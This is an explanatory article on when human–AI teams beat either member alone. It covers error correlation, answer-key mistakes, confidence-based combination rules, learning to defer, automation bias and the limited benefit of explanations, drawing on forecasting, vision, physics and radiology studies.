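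The ForecastBench correlation of 0.963 is weak evidence that people and GPT-5 make the same mistakes, because the scores behind it are hard to trust. Answering 50% to every question would give a mean squared error of 0.25, yet the human forecasts scored 0.514 and GPT-5's scored 0.451. GPT-5's deliberately unreasonable forecasts scored 0.216, much better than its serious ones. This could happen if many of the recorded outcomes were reversed, which would make people and GPT-5 appear to share the same large errors.

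The researchers also tested whether a formula for combining human and AI forecasts still works on a new topic. They fitted it to every topic but one and applied it to the remaining topic. On experiments about immigration attitudes, its error was about six times that of a formula fitted to the same topic. On experiments about how an issue's framing affects opinion, the two did about equally well. The formula also rescales the human's forecasts, so the larger error doesn't necessarily mean that the overlap between human and AI errors had changed. But it does show that an organisation can't assume its old weights will suit new questions.

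### What raises a measured correlation

Even with sound data, people who share no mistakes can have highly correlated errors when they forecast yes-or-no events. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters estimate each chance independently, typically missing it by 10 percentage points. Both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors correlate at 0.95, almost entirely because of luck that no forecaster could have predicted.

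Averaging the two forecasts would reduce their mean squared error by only about 2%, but it would remove half of the error that better forecasting could have avoided. A high correlation on such questions can therefore hide a worthwhile gain. The shared luck doesn't affect Byun and Wilder's γ, which compares forecasts only among cases with the same outcome, and γ is zero in this example.

Cases that are hard for everyone also raise the correlation. Suppose half the cases are so easy that both members are always right, and on the other half both guess between two answers. Their guesses are independent, but φ across all the cases is 0.33. It would be 0.44 with four easy cases for every hard one, and zero if a researcher tested only the hard cases. The same pair can therefore have very different correlations on different test sets.

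Shared sources are another cause of overlapping errors. If a person and an AI both base an election forecast on the same polls, a flaw in the polls misleads them both. Language models also learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may pick up common misconceptions. Giving the person and the AI different information could reduce this overlap, but it would help little with cases that are hard for everyone. It may also be difficult, because a language model may already have learned what a prompt leaves out. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to ignore the background information for ForecastBench questions, the correlation hardly changed, though the doubts about that dataset apply to this result too.

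The choice of measure also matters. Some researchers report the correlation between underlying scores, as in the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, and others report φ, the correlation between the errors themselves. Suppose each member errs whenever their score falls below a cut-off. If both are right on 75% of cases and their scores correlate at 0.5, φ is only about 0.31. A reader who missed the difference in measures would think the two numbers described different pairs.

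φ also discards the direction of errors in numerical estimates, which determines whether the errors cancel. The right measure is the correlation between signed errors when the estimates are averaged, and φ together with both error rates when the team chooses between two answers.

### People and image classifiers

Researchers who study vision have compared human and machine errors for years, because similar errors might mean that the two recognise objects in similar ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, written κ:

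κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two members count as agreeing on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. In the earlier example, the human is right on 70% of cases, the AI is right on 80%, and φ is 0.4. They agree on 76.7% of cases, and expected agreement is 62%, so κ is 0.39. When both members are equally accurate, κ equals φ.

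Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers were highly consistent with one another in their errors, and people somewhat less so, but that people's errors had very little in common with classifiers' errors. According to a reviewer's summary on the NeurIPS page for *Beyond accuracy* (2020), even a classifier modelled on the primate visual system had very little in common with people.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. For two equally accurate members, a κ of 0.4 is what we would see if one copied the other's response on 40% of cases and answered independently on the rest.

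When the human and the AI differ in accuracy, κ can't reach 1, and a low value can be misleading. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of cases and a human on 70%. Even if the human is wrong on every case that the AI gets wrong, κ is only 0.05. The errors would seem almost unrelated, even though the human couldn't correct any of the AI's. So as AI systems improve, the measured overlap between their errors and people's may fall even though people have fewer errors to correct.

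Klein and colleagues also reanalysed a 2021 comparison of people with 52 classifiers on distorted images. They confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with the classifiers, but people were also closer to one another in accuracy, which alone would tend to raise κ. The estimates for individual classifiers were too uncertain to rank most of them reliably. With 400 images, the 95% interval around a κ of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the original comparison. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses from each member, far more than many studies of human–AI teams collect.

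More recent classifiers' errors still differ considerably from people's. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, measured κ between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of distorted images. If a person and a classifier were each right on 75% of images, this range would leave an opportunity of about 10% to 16%, which is plenty of room for a gain, at least on images this difficult.

### Could a second AI take the human's place?

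An organisation could also try to get different errors by adding a second AI, which is usually cheaper than a person. However, several recent studies suggest that language models are less varied than one would expect given how many there are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

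Agreement between two AIs can therefore be falsely reassuring. If a second AI tends to repeat the first one's wrong answers, a team that investigates only their disagreements will miss many errors. But the results don't show that a person would do better. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and one that misleads most language models may mislead people as well. The measure also covers only cases where both models fail, so it doesn't show how often a second model is right when the first is wrong.

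*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Taken at face value, this makes the three models together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. But the human and AI figures come from different questions, and unpredictable outcomes can raise the correlation between any two forecasters who answer the same questions. The models' errors are probably more correlated than people's, but perhaps by less than this comparison suggests.

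A second AI can also be useless because the first is much stronger. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 with web search. The other four solved between 21 and 46, but none solved the problem that Astra missed. Adding any of them would have created disagreements but no chance to correct Astra.

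In the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a classifier's errors differed more from a person's than from a second classifier's. This may not be true of language models, whose errors may be more similar to people's because they learn from human writing.

### Errors in the answer key

All these measurements depend on an answer key, and people wrote most of the keys. If the person who wrote a key makes the same mistake as the human on the team, the human's wrong answer is marked correct. A correct answer from the AI then looks like an error that the human could have fixed.

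In the example with a φ of 0.4, suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 of the 1,000 cases. At the extreme, the human makes the same mistake as the key on all 30, and the AI is right on all of them.

| Per 1,000 cases | In reality | According to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 700 | 730 |
| AI right | 800 | 770 |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 67 | 97 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 167 | 137 |

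An answer key that is 97% accurate makes the opportunity for humans to correct the AI look almost half again as large as it is, and makes the AI's lead look like four percentage points instead of ten. The AI appears to be right on 59% of disagreements when it is actually right on 71%. An organisation that trusted this key could adopt a rule that overrides the AI too often, and its records would wrongly show that the rule was working.

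The problem grows as AI improves, because mistakes in the answer key then make up a larger share of the AI's apparent errors. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had failed on several more problems. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right each time. Without this check, each problem would have been counted as one that the expert got right and the AI got wrong.

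*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale. The researchers had physicists examine questions from six widely used physics tests and identified 308 apparent AI errors. Only 19 were real. In 95 cases, the AI's answer was right but the grading program had rejected it, sometimes because the AI had written the same expression in a different form. In the other 194, the question or the reference answer was flawed.

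The 94% figure can't be applied to all apparent AI errors, because for four of the six tests the physicists examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer key is more likely to be wrong on a question that a strong model repeatedly fails. Many of the flawed questions were also ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption, which is different from an expert getting the answer wrong. Still, counting all 308 as chances for a physicist to correct the AI would have been a serious mistake.

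Checking only the disputed answers can introduce bias. Chandra and colleagues found the mistakes in their answer key because Astra's answers didn't match it. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked the key. Corrections of this kind can raise the AI's score but never lower it.

An answer key written by an AI creates the opposite problem. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It overrated models from the same company most. In a study of human–AI teams, such a key would hide some of the AI's errors and penalise people who had noticed them.

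Some outcomes don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as the path a hurricane took. When the answer key rests only on expert opinion, an organisation could ask new experts to review the disputed cases without telling them which answer came from the AI. It could mix in a random sample of cases on which the human, the AI and the key all agreed. Reviewing the disputed cases would correct the estimates of opportunity and risk, and reviewing the sample would indicate roughly how many errors all three shared.

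## Can confidence show whose answer to take?

When a person and an AI disagree, comparing their confidence to decide whose answer to take can mislead the team even when both are calibrated.

### Two calibrated members and a bad rule

Suppose two members, A and B, judge the same 100 cases.

| | A's confidence | A right | B's confidence | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 cases | 75% | 25 | 60% | 30 |
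| Second 50 cases | 75% | 50 | 90% | 45 |

Each member is right on 75 of the 100 cases, and both are calibrated. A is right on 75% of the answers given at 75% confidence, and B is right on 60% of those given at 60% and 90% of those given at 90%. A rule that takes the more confident answer follows A on the first 50 cases, where A gets 25 right, and B on the second 50, where B gets 45 right. The total is 70, fewer than either member gets alone. Taking the less confident answer would get 80 right.

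The rule fails because A's 75% is an average over two groups of cases. A is right half the time when B reports 60% confidence, and always right when B reports 90%. Calibration describes each member's record separately, but to choose between them, the team needs to know how often A is right at each level of confidence B reports.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this problem affects nearly every rule. The theorem covers teams of two or more members who each report the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Every member is calibrated, so when a member reports 30%, the answer is yes in 30% of cases. A rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities.

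They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member for every set of cases and calibrated members. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same member, except possibly when someone reports exactly 0% or 100%. If that member reports exactly 50%, the rule must also break the tie the same way each time. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident member can therefore all be less accurate than the least accurate member.

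The proof constructs a set of cases that defeats any given rule. This is a small version for the rule that follows whoever is more confident:

| Patients | Ill? | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |

Both members are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives five patients a 40% chance of being ill, and two of them are. If each member diagnoses illness whenever their probability is above 50%, each gets 29 of the 34 patients right. The rule diagnoses illness in all 34 and gets 28 right. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 28 right.

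The table also shows a way around the theorem. The patient is healthy whenever one member reports 40% and the other 80%, so a team that had learned this from past cases would make no errors. The Bayesian combination model and the logistic formula also learn from data on joint performance. Even then, confidence is not always useful. Yáñez and colleagues found that all-classifier teams labelled noisy images more accurately when the formula ignored the classifiers' confidence.

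A team of several members can also outperform each of them by majority vote if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. But nobody can guarantee that a person's errors are independent of an AI's.

A team can also safely follow a calibrated member who reports 0% or 100%, because a calibrated member is always right when certain. Peng and colleagues suggest putting one member in charge and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. This is sensible, but people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so following them isn't guaranteed to be safe.

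The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a team in a particular hospital could still succeed. The result also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. If we instead score probabilities by squared error, averaging the members' probabilities always does at least as well as the worse member. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

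### Calibrating an AI to its partner

Even someone who uses an AI's confidence sensibly can go wrong if it is calibrated only on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, explain how. Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 200 patients, with 50 in each cell of this table:

| Share of patients who are ill | Doctor less suspicious | Doctor more suspicious |
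|---|---|---|
| AI reports 40% | 10% | 70% |
| AI reports 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI is calibrated, because 40% of the patients in the top row and 60% of those in the bottom row are ill. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because 55% of the patients who worry the doctor more are ill, compared with 45% of the others. But when the doctor is more suspicious and the AI reports 60%, most patients are healthy. This could happen if a harmless scar looks like a tumour to both.

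A sensible doctor becomes more willing to treat a patient when either their own suspicion or the AI's figure rises. A doctor who does this can be right about at most 70% of these patients, by treating everyone except those in the top-left cell. Reaching 75% would require treating the more worrying patients when the AI's figure is 40% but not when it is 60%, a policy few doctors would discover. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many situations like this exist, even with a perfectly calibrated AI and a person whose confidence rises with the true probability.

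They call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the true probability never falls when either one's confidence rises. The alignment error is the largest such fall, which here is 40 percentage points (from 80% to 40% in the bottom row). If this error is small, a sensible policy can come close to the best one. For plain accuracy, the gap between the two is at most 2.5 times the alignment error.

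Their solution is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, when the doctor is more suspicious, the AI would report 70% instead of 40%, and 40% instead of 60%. When the doctor is less suspicious, it would report 10% instead of 40%, and 80% instead of 60%. The doctor could then treat everyone for whom the AI reports more than 50% and be right 75% of the time.

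To do this, a hospital must record the doctor's confidence before showing the AI's figure, and must know the outcomes of past cases at each level of confidence. The adjusted figure already combines both judgements, so this is close to showing the doctor the result of a formula.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effect in existing data on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People with AI outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the alignment was best. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

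Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran their own experiment, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people for a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was equally well calibrated, but the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the worst-aligned group, participants tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more of them than the AI's probability suggested.

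Participants who first guessed the less likely colour switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. This difference is hard to credit entirely to alignment, because changing the visible cards also changed how good the participants' own evidence was. The best accuracy a sensible player could reach was also nearly the same in every group, so the limit described by the theory explains little of the difference.

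A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its members saw cards skewed the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers recalibrated the AI to participants' confidence, using data from 302 other people. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants chose the more likely colour only about two percentage points more often. The researchers expect finer calibration to help more. So far, little evidence shows that correcting misalignment produces large gains, though there is good evidence that misalignment is possible.

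### When a less accurate AI is the better partner

An AI with better discrimination can be a better partner than a more accurate one, because its confidence helps the person decide when to follow it. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows when this happens, using the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination.

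In the simplest version of their model, the person is right on a share c of cases and knows it, while the AI is right on a share θ. The AI's confidence, on a suitable scale, follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. The centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2). The person should follow the AI only when its confidence is above a switch point, where the AI's chance of being right equals c. The team's accuracy is then:

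A = θ[1 − Φ(r)] + c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)]

r = (logit(c) − logit(θ)) / d − d/2

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first term of A covers the AI's right answers above the switch point. The second covers all the cases below it, where the person relies on their own answer. For a person who is right on 70% of cases, the formula gives:

| AUROC of the AI's confidence | Team accuracy, AI right on 70% | Team accuracy, AI right on 80% |
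|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 73.0% | 80.2% |
| 0.75 | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| 0.90 | 83.3% | 87.5% |

An AI that is right on 70% of cases, with a confidence AUROC of 0.90, is a better partner than one that is right on 80% with an AUROC of 0.75. The first AI's confidence lets the person identify most of its errors and substitute their own answers. This helps only if the person can get some of those cases right. If the person is near chance, they should always follow the AI, and only its accuracy matters.

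The formula assumes that the person is just as likely to be right when the AI is unsure as when it is confident. If the person is less accurate on the cases where the AI is unsure, the gain will be smaller.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. Each person worked with one of five AIs.

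| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, yet it helped them more than any of the first three AIs did. If the errors were independent, always picking the correct answer when either the person or this AI had it would have given about 81% accuracy, so people chose between the two answers very well.

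However, conditions were favourable because participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials and could quickly learn what the AI's confidence meant. Few workplaces provide such feedback. An AUROC of 0.99 is also exceptionally high, and organisations may rarely have to give up accuracy to get better discrimination. When Li and Steyvers compared versions of older language models on a reading test, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.84, so the more accurate models usually discriminated better too.

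*The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), by the same researchers, paired people and classifiers from the earlier image experiment and used a formula to choose between their answers. Pairs were more accurate when either member discriminated better, but the effect of the AI's discrimination was about half as large as the theory predicted. One likely reason is that some images were hard for both members, which the theory doesn't account for.

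### Learning to defer

A team can also train an AI to predict which cases a person will get right, instead of comparing the person's reported confidence with the AI's. The AI answers some cases itself and passes the rest to the person. Researchers call this learning to defer.

Earlier systems handed a case to a person when their own confidence was low, without considering whether the person would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of an AI that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Passing these cases to a doctor makes sense only if the doctor is better at them. If the doctor is even worse, the AI should answer despite its low confidence.

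They therefore train the AI to minimise the error of the whole team:

team loss = Σ [(1 − s_i) × (AI's loss on case i) + s_i × (human's loss on case i)]

Here s_i is 1 if the AI passes on case i and 0 if it answers. If the person's loss were the same on every case, this would reduce to the older method, which has a fixed penalty for passing.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a practical way to train such a system. They add one more option, "defer", to the labels that a classifier can choose. The loss on each training case is:

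loss = −log p(correct label) − h × log p(defer)

Here h is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The classifier can always reduce its loss by learning the correct label, but it can reduce it by deferring only when the person was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution to this training problem is the best possible rule, which defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI.

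Each training case needs both the correct answer and the person's answer, which is expensive to collect. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had people's labels for only a small share of a large set of photographs, so they trained a second model to predict which of the others people would mislabel. They used real people's labels to simulate the human teammate, who was right on 95.2% of images. The team was right on 96.3%. The AI labeled about half the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those.

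A simpler method estimated the person's and the AI's confidence separately and took the answer with the higher confidence. It reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone. The same kind of network can reach 96.2% alone when fully tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that deferral would improve on a strong AI.

Deferral can also treat groups unequally. In another experiment, the team had to flag offensive tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for the simulated person, but it grew to 45 points when Mozannar and Sontag combined the two by comparing their confidence.

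### When the people or the cases change

These methods assume that future people and cases will resemble those in the training data. Suppose an AI has learned to defer on a group of patients for whom the doctor is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. If a new doctor is right only 70% of the time, the AI will still defer, and accuracy for that group will be ten percentage points lower than if the AI had answered. Similarly, a new scanner could make the AI less accurate on images it has learned to handle itself.

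A hospital might not notice either problem. Once the system is running, doctors see only the cases that the AI passes on, so nobody records how the doctors would have done on the others. Sending a random sample of cases to both the AI and a doctor would show this, but it would take some extra work.

Researchers are working on some of these problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is about teams whose experts change. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for cases that change over time and for training data that lacks some of the experts' answers.

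CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, is a well-known medical version of the idea. It works with an existing diagnostic AI and learns the confidence levels at which clinicians are more accurate than the AI. On past mammograms from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. But this was a hypothetical use of old records, so it could not show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the cases that CoDoC passed to them.

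*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the AI was better at early scarring. On a measure similar to AUROC, the system scored 0.92 on the researchers' own test data but 0.87 and 0.86 on outside data. A modest drop like this is common when the mix of patients changes.

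The MASAI screening trial tested a more cautious form of routing on real patients, since a radiologist still read nearly every mammogram.

### How sure an AI sounds

A chatbot usually answers without giving a confidence figure, so readers have to infer from the wording how reliable the answer is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal confidence. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match each model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

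An AI can therefore have informative confidence that its partner never sees. In the model from Li and Steyvers, a person and an AI each right on 70% of cases reach 83.3% together if the AI's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the AI words all its answers with almost equal certainty, so that the person can distinguish right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.60, the team reaches 73.0%. Better wording could recover much of the difference without making the AI more accurate.

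### Errors at full confidence

Better wording can't help when the AI is as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at its highest confidence and gets 20 wrong. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person will miss all 20 errors.

The person's confidence could still help, but only if it were extremely good at separating their correct objections from their mistaken ones. Suppose the AI gets 980 of 1,000 questions right, and the person is right on 14 of its 20 errors but wrong on 196 of the questions it gets right. The person is then right in only 14 of their 210 disagreements with the AI, or about 7%. If they are highly confident in 10 of the 14 correct objections, following their confident objections helps the team only if they are equally confident in fewer than 10 of the 196 mistaken ones. Otherwise, the team needs evidence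 about the question itself, such as a test that the AI's code fails or a medical record that the AI never saw.

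## Do people still judge independently after seeing the AI's answer?

Seeing an AI's answer can make a person more accurate but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In the earlier example, the human is right on 700 of 1,000 cases and the AI on 800, with a φ of 0.4. The AI alone is right on 167 cases, and the human alone on 67. Suppose the human now sees the AI's answers and switches to them in 150 of the 167 cases, but also in 47 of the 67 where the AI is wrong.

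| Per 1,000 cases | Before seeing the AI's answers | After seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 700 | 803 |
| Only the human right | 67 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 133 | 180 |
| φ | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The human's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, and the team slightly outperforms the AI. But the human corrects only 20 of the AI's 200 errors, down from 67. The final answers are therefore much less useful as a second opinion. Oracle selection could reach 86.7% with the human's first answers, but only 82.0% with the final ones.

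Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Experience doesn't necessarily prevent it. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when they saw incorrect AI predictions.

In ordinary use, automation bias is hard to distinguish from justified trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking it as carefully. Patients' death rates didn't change, but that is a rough measure of missed or wrong diagnoses.

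### Testing whether explanations help

Many developers hope that explanations will prevent blind copying, because a person who sees the AI's reasons should notice when they are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In two of them, participants classified each of 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative. In the third, participants answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

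The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in pilot studies were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. On the logic questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Participants earned a bonus for high accuracy, but they couldn't get it on the reviews by copying the AI.

Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of these also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

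- reasons for the AI's answer
- reasons for each of the two likeliest answers
- reasons for the AI's answer when it was confident, and for both answers when it was not

For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that either a program or a researcher had picked. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote short arguments, including plausible ones for wrong answers. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

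Every kind of human-AI team was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding reasons for the AI's answer gave 88%, and no type of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence in any task.

The AI's confidence could account for the whole gain on beer reviews. Seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who accepted its answers on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the less confident 25 themselves, with the usual 82% accuracy, they would get another 20 or 21 right, for a total of 89%. People may find those reviews harder than average, so this doesn't prove that participants followed such a rule. But to help any further, an explanation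 would have had to provide information that the confidence figure didn't.

On beer reviews and logic questions, seeing reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, people who saw the reasons did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors on book reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less. Their general conclusion, that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, therefore fits two of the three tasks.

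When the AI was unsure, giving people reasons for both answers made them disagree with it more often. It didn't make them significantly more accurate overall.

### Explanations in other studies

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw only an AI's predictions and people who also saw explanations. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). In a larger set of 33 comparisons, people with explained advice scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than unaided people, but the advice itself could have produced most of that gain.

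Schemmer and colleagues counted a displayed confidence figure as an explanation, so their estimate doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The later, larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues separated confidence figures from explanations and also found no benefit from explanations.

Medical studies show that doctors' accuracy can depend heavily on whether the AI is right. In one study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), an AI explained its diagnosis of each image. Doctors were right 92.8% of the time when its advice was correct and 23.6% when it was wrong. With more general explanations, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%. The AI may have erred on harder images, which would account for part of the gap between correct and incorrect advice but would matter less when comparing the two kinds of explanation. With explanations of the individual diagnosis, doctors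 were 7.5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong.

Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations it was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

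Language models write more fluent explanations, but these haven't clearly helped either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI to help predict strangers' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. Links to sources look more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on a model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

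### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

People can also use an AI badly by giving its advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, the researchers showed them an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

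Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each one changed their mind. To limit the effect of memory, one group waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again. Another group always gave an unaided assessment first. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

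The average combines gains and losses. The AI helped the radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made them do worse when it gave an intermediate probability. Extra information never makes people who use it correctly do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been misinterpreting the AI's probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined the evidence with a formula for log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

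final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

An ideal radiologist would give full weight to their own judgement (d = 1) and count only what the AI adds to it, also at full weight (b = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent source, although both judgements were based on the same X-ray.

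Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist estimates from an X-ray that a patient has a 50% chance of having it, and the AI reports 30%. Because 30% is well above the 10% base rate, a radiologist who assumes the AI's judgement is independent treats it as further evidence of illness. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises from 50% to about 59%. But the AI may have detected the same shadow the radiologist saw and given it a lower probability. If only 40% of patients with this pair of judgements are ill, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

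The researchers looked for this pattern in the data. In 23% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the average error in those cases. In another 52%, ignoring the overlap would push the radiologist in the right direction but possibly too far, and the AI also did some harm in these cases. The AI clearly helped in the remaining 25%, and these gains almost exactly offset the losses.

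Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The AI would generally decide the cases where it is confident, and radiologists would handle the uncertain ones. The best division depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to a radiologist's time, which the researchers value at $10 per patient. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI would decide almost everything. If a missed case is extremely costly, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every X-ray, the most accurate division would lead to fewer costly errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

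The researchers assume that radiologists would judge as they did in the experiment, but radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases might become more suspicious. The researchers also assume that radiologists will keep misreading the AI. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

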